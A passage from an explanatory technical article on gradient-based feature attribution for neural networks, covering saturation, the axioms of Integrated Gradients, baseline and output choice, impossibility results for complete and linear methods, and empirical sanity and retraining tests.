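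| Method | Where it takes slopes | Can signs cancel? | What a zero means | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | at x | no | f is level in x_j at x | 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | at x | no | f is level in x_j at x, or x_j is 0 | 0.034 |
| SmoothGrad | around x | yes | the slopes average to zero | 0.045 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | around x | no | every sampled slope is zero | 0.0035 |
| VarGrad | around x | no | all the sampled slopes are equal | 0.0015 |
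| Integrated Gradients | from x′ to x | yes | the slopes average to zero, or x_j equals x′_j | 0.993 |
| D_j | over a chosen distribution | no | the slope is zero with probability one | 2.5 |

The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. At x = 0.1 the slope is 3.03, about 90 times larger, although the output there is only 0.393. This is called saturation. Once an input has had most of its effect, the function becomes nearly flat and the slope no longer reflects that effect. The slope at x = 1 correctly predicts the effect of a small change there, whereas Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving from 0 to 1.

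SmoothGrad hardly helps here because noise of 0.15 rarely moves the input onto the steep part of the curve. D is large because it averages over a distribution that includes the steep part, but this also means that D is not specific to the input x = 1.

Image classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gradually brightens a photograph from black to full brightness. The network's output for the correct class rises early and then stays almost flat.

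The steep part also makes the integral harder to approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points. For the example function, their formula gives 0.874 with 20 points and 0.985 with 300. Most of the error comes from taking the slope at the far end of each step. Taking it at the middle gives 0.991 with 20 points.

### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps of deep networks often have bright pixels scattered across the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three possible explanations. The network may really rely on those pixels, its derivatives may change erratically between nearly identical images, or saturation may make the derivatives small at pixels that matter.

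The slope of a network built from max(0, z) jumps at its kinks. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the number of jumps can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, and the gradient of a deep network locally resembles white noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) studied this effect in untrained networks with one input and 200 units per layer.

Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small to see. A trained classifier labeled every intermediate image correctly, but its derivatives with respect to a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

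Averaging gradients can remove the effect of a small ripple in a function. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, SmoothGrad approaches 1, the slope of the underlying line, because the average of the gradients over the noise is the gradient of the averaged function, and averaging flattens the ripple. SmoothGrad-Squared approaches 51 because squaring the gradients before averaging keeps the ripple's contribution, as it does in D_j.

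Even for SmoothGrad, 50 copies may be too few. The slopes in this example have a standard deviation of about 7, so the standard error of their mean over 50 copies is about 1, as large as the correct answer. The noise must also be wide enough to cover several ripples. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that very small noise had little effect on networks, because most copies stayed within the same linear piece.

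SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, although Seo and colleagues argue that it does not. They expand SmoothGrad as the slope at x plus terms with higher derivatives and find no separate smoothing term, but adding those terms to the slope smooths it. In the ripple example, adding them multiplies 10 cos(1000x) by exp(−500,000σ²), which is practically zero when σ = 0.15.

Smilkov and colleagues only conjecture that meaningless fluctuations in the derivative cause the speckle in saliency maps. If a network does respond to tiny changes in scattered pixels, smoothing the map hides a real dependence.

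### The axioms of Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method by axioms, meaning properties that they think any attribution method should have:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one variable and have different outputs, that variable gets a nonzero score.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
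- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Linearity.** The scores for af + bg are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g.
- **Zero credit for an unused variable.** If f does not depend on x_j, the score of x_j is zero.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two variables never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails the first axiom because of saturation. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the change in input, 2, to get a score of 1.

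D_j also depends only on the function and is zero for unused variables. It isn't linear, because doubling f multiplies D_j by four, and it isn't complete, because the D_j don't add up to any particular output.

The axiom about unused variables requires them to score zero, but a zero score doesn't prove that a variable is unused. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for some questions about a model, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing.

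Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods, which integrate slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the axiom on unused variables. They claimed that, of these methods, only the one using the straight path also satisfies symmetry. The choice of path can change the scores when variables interact. For the function x_1x_2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path gives each variable a score of ½. If x_1 changes first, x_2 is still 0, so the slope in x_1 is 0 and x_2 gets the full score of 1.

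Both parts of the claim need correcting. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the supporting theorem comes from economics, where it divides costs that never fall as demand rises. A network's output can fall as its inputs rise, so paths that double back, which the theorem excludes, also satisfy the axioms. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that the symmetry axiom also allows curved paths, because a method can follow a straight line whenever the axiom applies and a curve whenever it does not.

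*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that Integrated Gradients is unique under stronger axioms. For example, among methods that use a single path on which no variable doubles back, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and invariance to units. Measuring age in months instead of years makes the slope 12 times smaller and the change in age 12 times larger, so the Integrated Gradients score stays the same. D_j is not invariant to units because it depends only on the slope.

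Attributions can also be averaged over several paths. The Shapley value, from game theory, changes the variables one at a time from baseline to input and averages each variable's effect over every possible order. For min(x_1, x_2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x_1, because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective. For inputs distributed uniformly on a square, such as 0 to 3 in each variable, the average squared derivatives D_1 and D_2 are both ½, because each variable is the smaller one half the time.

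In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) raise a more basic objection, that the axioms themselves are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and zero credit for unused variables force the scores to equal the slope times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is stable under small changes to f, the curvature of f limits the remainder. The remainder can still be large. For 1 − exp(−5x) with a baseline of 0, the slope at x = 1 times the change is 0.034, but completeness requires a score of 0.993.

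Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the requirement that scores be linear in the function, and build them from the scores of functions that are 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. In their two-variable example, the score of x_1 is the average output with x_1 fixed and x_2 free. For f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 on the unit square, x_1 therefore gets a score of ½, although f does not depend on it. Such a score may describe the output well, but it is unsuitable for detecting which variables f depends on.

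### Choosing a baseline

An attribution score can depend heavily on the baseline. For the function 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the score is 0.993 with baseline 0, 0.075 with baseline 0.5, and 0 with baseline 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image. Both properties matter because an imperceptible change to a picture can bring the network's output for some class to zero, and attributions computed with that picture as the baseline may then reflect the change. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, as gradient times input does.

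*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the same problem for a medical model. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but a baseline of 0 would give that level no credit for the predicted risk. The article considers several alternatives for images. The valid image furthest from the input differs from it at every pixel but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy removes detail, but pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit. A random image can match some pixels by chance.

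Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces such accidents. A method called expected gradients draws a random baseline and a random point on the path each time:

EG_j = E[(x_j − X′_j) · ∂f/∂x_j (X′ + T(x − X′))],

where X′ is the baseline and T is uniform between 0 and 1. With baselines uniform between 0 and 1, the score in the saturation example is 0.192. It explains why the output is above average, instead of why it is above the output at 0.

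Whoever uses the score still has to choose the distribution, as with D_j. For the loan applicant, someone the model just barely approves may be a better comparison than a row of zeros or a population average.

### Choosing which output to differentiate

A classifier usually computes a score z_c for each class, often called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

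p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_i exp(z_i).

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities don't change. But it also adds the slope of g to the slope of every score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that score gradients alone may reveal little about how a model tells classes apart.

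Suppose two classes have scores z_1 = 2x_1 + 10x_2 and z_2 = 10x_2. The class probabilities depend only on x_1, because the term 10x_2 is common to both scores. For the first class's score, D_1 is 4 and D_2 is 100, but for its probability D_2 is 0. Both values of D_2 are correct, because the score and the probability are different functions of the inputs.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a large image classifier. In an altered version of the network, heat maps based on class scores highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while maps based on probabilities were the same as in the original network.

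Probabilities have their own drawback, which is saturation. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a formula equivalent to

∂p_c/∂x_j = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x_j − Σ_i p_i · ∂z_i/∂x_j).

If all the scores have the same slope, the bracket is zero, so any shared function g cancels. The bracket also approaches zero as p_c approaches 1, which is the same flattening that weakens a penalty on the slopes of probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, especially for path methods, but suggest class scores for methods affected by vanishing slopes. Path methods did better with class scores in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), though.

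Differentiating the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), avoids both problems here. With two classes, the log-odds equal z_1 − z_2, so the shared function cancels, and their slope in x_1 is 2 at every input. An auditor who wants to know whether a variable affects the probabilities can compute a saliency map or D_j from the derivatives of the log-odds.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why score gradients usually look meaningful if they could be almost anything. They suggest that class scores partly reflect how typical an image is of its class. When they trained networks to match the distribution of real images more closely, the maps became clearer. A clear map may therefore show what the network has learned about a class in general rather than what decided between that class and the others.

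### Language models and hidden layers

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token can't change by a small amount, so the derivative with respect to it does not exist. But a language model first converts each token to a list of numbers, its embedding, and we can differentiate with respect to those numbers. If e_i is the embedding of token i, the length of the gradient ∂f/∂e_i is a saliency score for the token. Gradient times input becomes the inner product of e_i with that gradient. Integrated Gradients scores each number in the embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these, which is meaningful because of completeness.

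Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline of all zeros for a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The words "how many" received high scores for numerical answers, as expected. The name "charles" received a high score for yes-or-no answers, which exposed an accidental correlation. They also applied the method to a translation system, with separate scores for each output token. "Morning" received most of the attribution for the German "Morgen". The translation system was so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 points per path.

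Path methods suit discrete inputs better than slopes at the data points do. The slopes at 0 and 1 were misleading for the two earlier functions of a yes-or-no variable, but Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 correctly gives a change of 1 for 3x² − 2x³ and 0 for x(1 − x). With a whole sentence, however, the path scales all the embeddings together. The all-zero baseline is not a valid input, and the points between it and the sentence don't correspond to actual text.

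One can estimate the effect of replacing a word by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two words' embeddings. For a few candidate words, it is easy enough to make each replacement and run the model again.

All these formulas also work inside a network if we treat a hidden layer's activations as the inputs and the layers after it as f. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish input attribution from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, but derivatives can be used for both. Scoring 4,096 activations by replacing them one at a time takes 4,096 extra evaluations per example, while Integrated Gradients with 50 points takes 50 backward passes to score them all for one output.

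Attribution scores for activations inside a network can be computed along two natural paths. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses the curve that the activations trace as the original input moves from its baseline. The other path is a straight line from the activations at the baseline to those at the input. Suppose the activations are h_1 = x and h_2 = x², and the output is h_1h_2. As x goes from 0 to 1, the curve gives h_1 a score of 1/3 and h_2 a score of 2/3, while the straight line gives each 1/2.

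Some interpretability researchers argue that the straight line is the canonical choice for hidden layers. They reason that a hidden layer has no natural axes, so the scores should make sense however we rotate the coordinates. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the activations are (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that one points along (1, 1), the activations have no component along the other, so it should get no credit. A path through (1, 0) leaves the (1, 1) direction, so for some functions it gives credit to the other axis. The straight line is the only path that gives that axis no credit whatever the function.

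The argument is weakest where a layer applies max(0, z) to each unit separately, because this operation treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. Critics also question completeness, because it requires counting slopes near the baseline, where the network may never operate. The baseline is also a free choice. If we use each layer's average activations as the baseline, the scores may not add up from one layer to the next, because passing one layer's average through the network generally doesn't produce the next layer's average.

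The rotation argument implies that, for a single example, all the credit goes to the direction from the baseline to the activations. This reveals nothing about how the network reuses directions across examples, so researchers combine scores from many examples. Signed scores could cancel, so some researchers take the root mean square, though the result no longer satisfies completeness. With a zero baseline and a linear function, the square of this combined score is D_j times the mean squared activation.

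## Does a zero attribution mean that the model ignores the variable?

A model can depend strongly on a variable whose attribution score is zero. With only one variable, completeness makes the Integrated Gradients score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For sin(2πx) with baseline 0 and input 1, both outputs are 0, so the score is 0. Yet the function varies between −1 and 1 along the way, and for inputs uniform between 0 and 1, D is (2π)²/2, or about 19.7. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, positive and negative slopes can cancel along the path. A variable can also get a large score even when small changes to it would not change the output.

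The function min(1, 2x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then stays at 1. With baseline 0 and input 1, the score is 1, although lowering x from 1 doesn't change the output until x falls below ½. The score is misleading only to someone who reads it as predicting the effect of a small change in x.

People do interpret zero scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how well the treatment worked.

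Both errors can occur at a single input. SHAP, a widely used method, computes Shapley values with baselines drawn from the data. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no variables, all four combinations are equally likely, and the outputs are as follows.

| | x_2 = 0 | x_2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x_1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), changing x_2 leaves the output at 1, while changing x_1 lowers it to 0. But the SHAP score is 0 for x_1 and −0.5 for x_2. Fixing x_1 first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, and fixing it after x_2 raises the average from 0.5 to 1, so the two effects cancel in its score. Fixing x_2 first lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs similar cases from continuous functions with bounded slopes, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature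 Attribution* (2026) reviews other cases.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of interpreting the scores can rule out such errors for every model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output stays constant or rises as x_j increases within a distance δ of its current value. The auditor applies a rule, which may involve chance, to the attribution scores for one input and answers "constant" or "rising". The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being correct across all models that are constant in that range. Its sensitivity is the lowest such probability across all models that rise in the specified way.

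A rule that ignores the scores and answers "rising" 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%, which add up to 100%. By the theorem, if the attribution method is complete and linear, specificity and sensitivity cannot add up to more than that. In the worst case, therefore, no rule based on the scores does better than guessing.

Linearity here is weaker than the axiom of the same name in the previous section. It requires that if f is a sum of single-variable functions, the score of x_j equals the score computed from its own term alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy this condition and completeness.

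The theorem also requires that some baselines lie outside the range of ±δ, and that the class of models be rich enough to include, for any behaviour inside the range, functions that continue it with straight lines outside. Networks of max(0, z) units can represent such functions if the behaviour inside the range is also made of straight pieces. Linear models are not rich enough, and their scores do reveal the slopes.

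The proof adjusts the function between the input and the baseline. For example, with input 1, baseline 0 and δ = 0.1, the function can behave in any way between 0.9 and 1.1 as long as f(1) = 0. A straight line then connects its value at 0.9 to whatever value at 0 produces the desired score.

| f(x) between 0.9 and 1.1 | f(0.9) | f(0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x − 1 (rising) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
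| 1 − x (falling) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (constant) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| x − 1 (rising) | −0.1 | −5 | 5 |

If f has other inputs but does not depend on them, their scores are zero, so the first three functions have identical lists of scores. A rule that outputs "rising" with probability p for one of them must do so for all three. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. The same argument works with many baselines if the slope of the line gives the right average output over them.

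### When the gradient does better

The theorem holds no matter how small δ is, because the scores still depend on the output at a distant baseline. The plain gradient has no baseline and is not complete. At the input, it is 0, 1 and −1 for the first three functions in the table, so it differs between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for small enough δ, a test based on the gradient perfectly separates functions that change by at most δε/2 within a distance δ from those that change by more than δε. Their proof chooses δ separately for each function, so the result does not hold when the same δ must work for every function in a rich class. For example, 0 and Kx² both have slope 0 at x = 0, but Kx² changes by Kδ² within a distance δ, and for any fixed δ this change can be made arbitrarily large by increasing K. The result does hold for a whole class if the second derivatives of its functions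 never exceed M in absolute value and δ is at most ε/(2M). Comparing the absolute value of the slope with ¾ε then always gives the right answer.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They take all the functions in a known class that have the same output as f at the input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general. It becomes informative if the slopes and curvature are known to be small, or if the developer guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

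For larger changes, the gradient can fail because of saturation, as it does for the ramp at input 1.

### Are the bad cases rare?

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained models behave like the functions in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that errors are common.

Let f(x) = ax² − x, where a is a standard normal random number, and suppose the baselines have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. At input 1, the score is 0.4a − 1, which is positive if a is above 2.5, and the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time, the function is rising at input 1 but the score is negative.

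Bilodeau and colleagues state that for functions ax^n − x the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time whenever the baselines' average nth power is between ½ and 1. Their calculation also requires the baselines to average zero, which they leave out of the statement. With a single baseline of 0.9 and n = 2, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because a score with such a close baseline behaves much like the gradient.

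The other evidence comes from experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test inputs. They varied one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how each network really responded. They then checked whether the scores predicted two things:

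- whether raising the variable gives a higher output than lowering it, which matters to someone seeking to reverse a decision;
- whether the output is unusually sensitive to the variable, which matters to someone looking for a misleading clue.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear function to the model's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, where each variable was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing.

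Some of the poor results on the first task probably come from how the experiment used the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a variable would help if its score was above some threshold. But Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the variable's value minus its baseline, so a positive slope gives a negative score when the value is below the baseline. They had centred the tabular data, so with a baseline of zero this happens for many inputs, and the prediction would often be wrong even for a linear model. With each variable's minimum as the baseline, the difference is never negative, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline. SHAP has the same problem because it compares inputs with the data as a whole. For a linear model, dividing each score by the difference from the baseline would solve it. The theorem is unaffected because it covers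 every possible rule for making predictions from the scores.

### Averages of absolute scores

Many people average the absolute scores over a dataset instead of relying on one input. This makes cancellation much less likely. For sin(2πx) with baseline 0 and inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the average absolute Integrated Gradients score is 2/π, or about 0.64.

If the slopes are continuous and the Integrated Gradients score of x_j is zero at every input in a box that contains the baseline, then f does not depend on x_j in that box. Every point on the path from the baseline to an input is also an input in the box, so its score is zero. The slope in x_j therefore integrates to zero from the baseline to every point on the path, so the slope must be zero along the whole path.

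Real data rarely fill such a box. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function that depends on x_1 on a ring-shaped support, although the SHAP score of x_1 is zero at every point of the ring. Computing SHAP scores involves evaluating f at combinations of values off the ring, and they chose the outputs there to make the scores cancel.

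Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores. The shuffled data cover every combination of values that the variables take individually. If the score of x_j is zero at all these combinations, f does not depend on x_j over them. They also prove a version for small scores. If f has d inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score of x_j is at most ε, then some function that ignores x_j differs from f by less than d²ε in mean square.

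This bound is weak when there are many inputs. The best constant approximation to f has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.25/d², which is 0.0025 for 10 inputs and 0.000025 for 100. Shuffling also creates unrealistic combinations of values, so a variable may get a large score because of how the model behaves on inputs that never occur in real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend the procedure for people who already use SHAP to discard variables, but say that better methods exist for that purpose. A simpler check is to redraw the variable and compare the model's outputs.

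### Giving up completeness or linearity

Completeness also conflicts with weak dependence on the input, another property that people expect of a saliency map. Many networks are piecewise linear, so within each region f(x) = w·x + b, with fixed slopes w and a constant b. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call a map weakly dependent on the input if it is the same at every point of such a region, as the gradient is. They define completeness more broadly than usual, requiring only that one can somehow recover the output from the input and its map, or recover the difference between the output and the baseline output from the input, the baseline and both their maps.

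They prove that no saliency map can have both properties for all piecewise linear functions. With d inputs, a linear piece has d + 1 parameters, but a map has only d numbers. Two different linear pieces must therefore share a map, and since their outputs differ somewhere in the region, one cannot recover both outputs from that map. The argument assumes that the map changes continuously with the parameters, since otherwise one could hide the constant term in the decimal digits of another number. With a baseline, the constant terms cancel if the input and baseline lie in the same region, but generally not otherwise.

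Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Slopes | Integrated Gradients scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to x_1 as to x_2, but the scores rank the variables in three different ways. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counterintuitive. Yet the slopes correctly describe small changes at each input, and the scores correctly divide up the rise from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces failures of this kind to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

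Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict by also giving scores to the network's constants. For a network of max(0, z) units with constants b_k,

f(x) = Σ_j x_j · ∂f/∂x_j + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k.

These terms add up to the output exactly, and the derivatives are the same throughout each linear region. In a network without constants, gradient times input alone adds up to the output. But a variable can still get a zero attribution when the function depends on it. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the formula assigns the whole output of 1 to the first constant and nothing to x.

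The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only methods that are both complete and linear, but other methods can still be unreliable. Random scores, for example, are neither complete nor linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's method is linear but not complete, and in the earlier example it gives a nonzero score to an unused variable.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give up both properties. Their method ranks the internal components of a language model, such as attention heads, by training a score for each one:

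1. Pick a random number k and a pair of contrasting prompts.
2. Run the model on one prompt, leaving roughly the k highest-scoring components alone and moving the others towards their values for the other prompt.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

In September 2026 the method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests whether a few components can reproduce a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing in the method, so the scores need not add up to any particular output. They also note that it directly optimises the task of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But if only the order of the scores matters, a score of zero has no special meaning and doesn't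 show that the model ignores a component.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model many times. Suppose the slope of f never exceeds L in size, and an auditor wants to know whether increasing x_j by up to δ ever raises the output by at least ε or never raises it at all. If the output rises by ε at some point, it is above its starting value everywhere within ε/L of that point. The auditor can therefore evaluate f at random points in the range and answer "yes" if any output is above the starting value, with no risk of a false alarm.

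According to Bilodeau and colleagues, each random point has a probability of 2ε/(Lδ) of detecting the rise. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this probability is 0.4, so five points have a 92% chance of detecting it. When ten variables can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the probability per point falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 22,000 evaluations, which they round to 20,000.

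This formula doesn't account for the ends of the range. If the output is highest at one end, as it is for a function that always increases, half of the interval around the highest point lies outside the range. The probability per point can then be as low as 0.2 for one variable and 0.2¹⁰ for ten, which raises the number of evaluations for ten variables to about 22 million.

An evenly spaced grid avoids the problem. With three values per variable, every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a grid point in each variable, which is less than ε/L = 0.01. The grid is therefore certain to detect the rise, using three evaluations for one variable and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten, plus one for the starting value. The number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method based on queries can avoid this growth in the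 worst case, even if each query also returns the gradient.

For an auditor who suspects a single attribute, a few evaluations per applicant take very little compute. Finding L is harder, because the limits one can prove for a deep network are often far above its actual slopes. If the best available limit is 100 instead of 1, the same guarantee for one variable takes about 250 evaluations instead of three.

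## How have gradient scores done when the right answer was known?

Measuring how often attribution scores mislead on trained networks is hard because nobody knows which inputs a large network uses. If an attribution map for a photograph of a cow highlights the grass, the map may be wrong, or the network may rely on grass. A map that highlights the cow looks better only because people look at the cow.

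Researchers have found four ways to test gradient scores. They can randomise the network and check that the gradient map changes, remove the highlighted inputs and train a new network, plant a cue for the network to learn, or build a network by hand so that they know how it works.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a minimal requirement, that a map reflecting what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

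Plain gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values at each max(0, z) unit during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, failed in the same way. Maps from both of these guided methods closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network.

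Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. When pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, coded as 0, and two unrelated networks have independent slopes at the rest. The multiplication makes both maps zero at every black pixel, so the rank correlation between their absolute scores is about 0.98. If the scores keep their signs, the correlation is 0. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Integrated Gradients scores did change when the weights were randomized, once the multiplication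 was left out. The shared outline is accurate when the baseline is black, because a black pixel then contributes nothing to any network's output. But a viewer can easily mistake it for something the network has learned.

Passing these tests shows very little. A method that displayed the network's weights in scrambled order would pass too.

### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to most methods for explaining networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper reports a similar analysis of a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's averaged activations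 were correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether a sentence was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment to some extent.

The paper acknowledges that a correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. A greater concern is results that are far better than chance but no better than the same analysis gives for a randomised network. The paper therefore proposes using randomised networks as the null hypothesis, much as Mandel and Barnett use shuffled columns.

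For example, suppose the correlation between a map and the position of a planted patch is 0.3. If an analyst repeats the calculation for 99 networks with random weights and none reaches 0.3, the p-value is 1/100. A single randomised network can't provide a p-value. The analyst can also randomise only one block of layers to find out where in the network the result arises, or use a partly trained network to find out when in training it arises.

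This test shows that training affected the map, but it can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. For example, two baselines give two sets of Integrated Gradients scores for the same output, and both sets may pass the test. The paper describes this as the deeper problem.

### Removing inputs and retraining

To test a method's maps, Hooker and colleagues used the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method had found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

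On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network was 76.7% accurate on intact images and 0.5% accurate when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on images altered this way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop without retraining came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on photographs of food and birds after 90% of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy counts as better.

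| Ranking of pixels | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking. The results on ImageNet were similar: 66.8% for the gradient, 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad.

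The gradient did poorly partly because of how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative slope came last, whereas a saliency map uses the size of the slope. When they squared the scores before ranking, so that only their size mattered, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did slightly better than random.

### What retraining measures

A retrained network's accuracy measures how much information about the class remains in the altered images. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that this is more informative about the dataset than about the network that produced the maps. In the AttributionLab experiment, a map that correctly highlighted the edge shape would do badly on this test, because a new network could learn to use the central shape.

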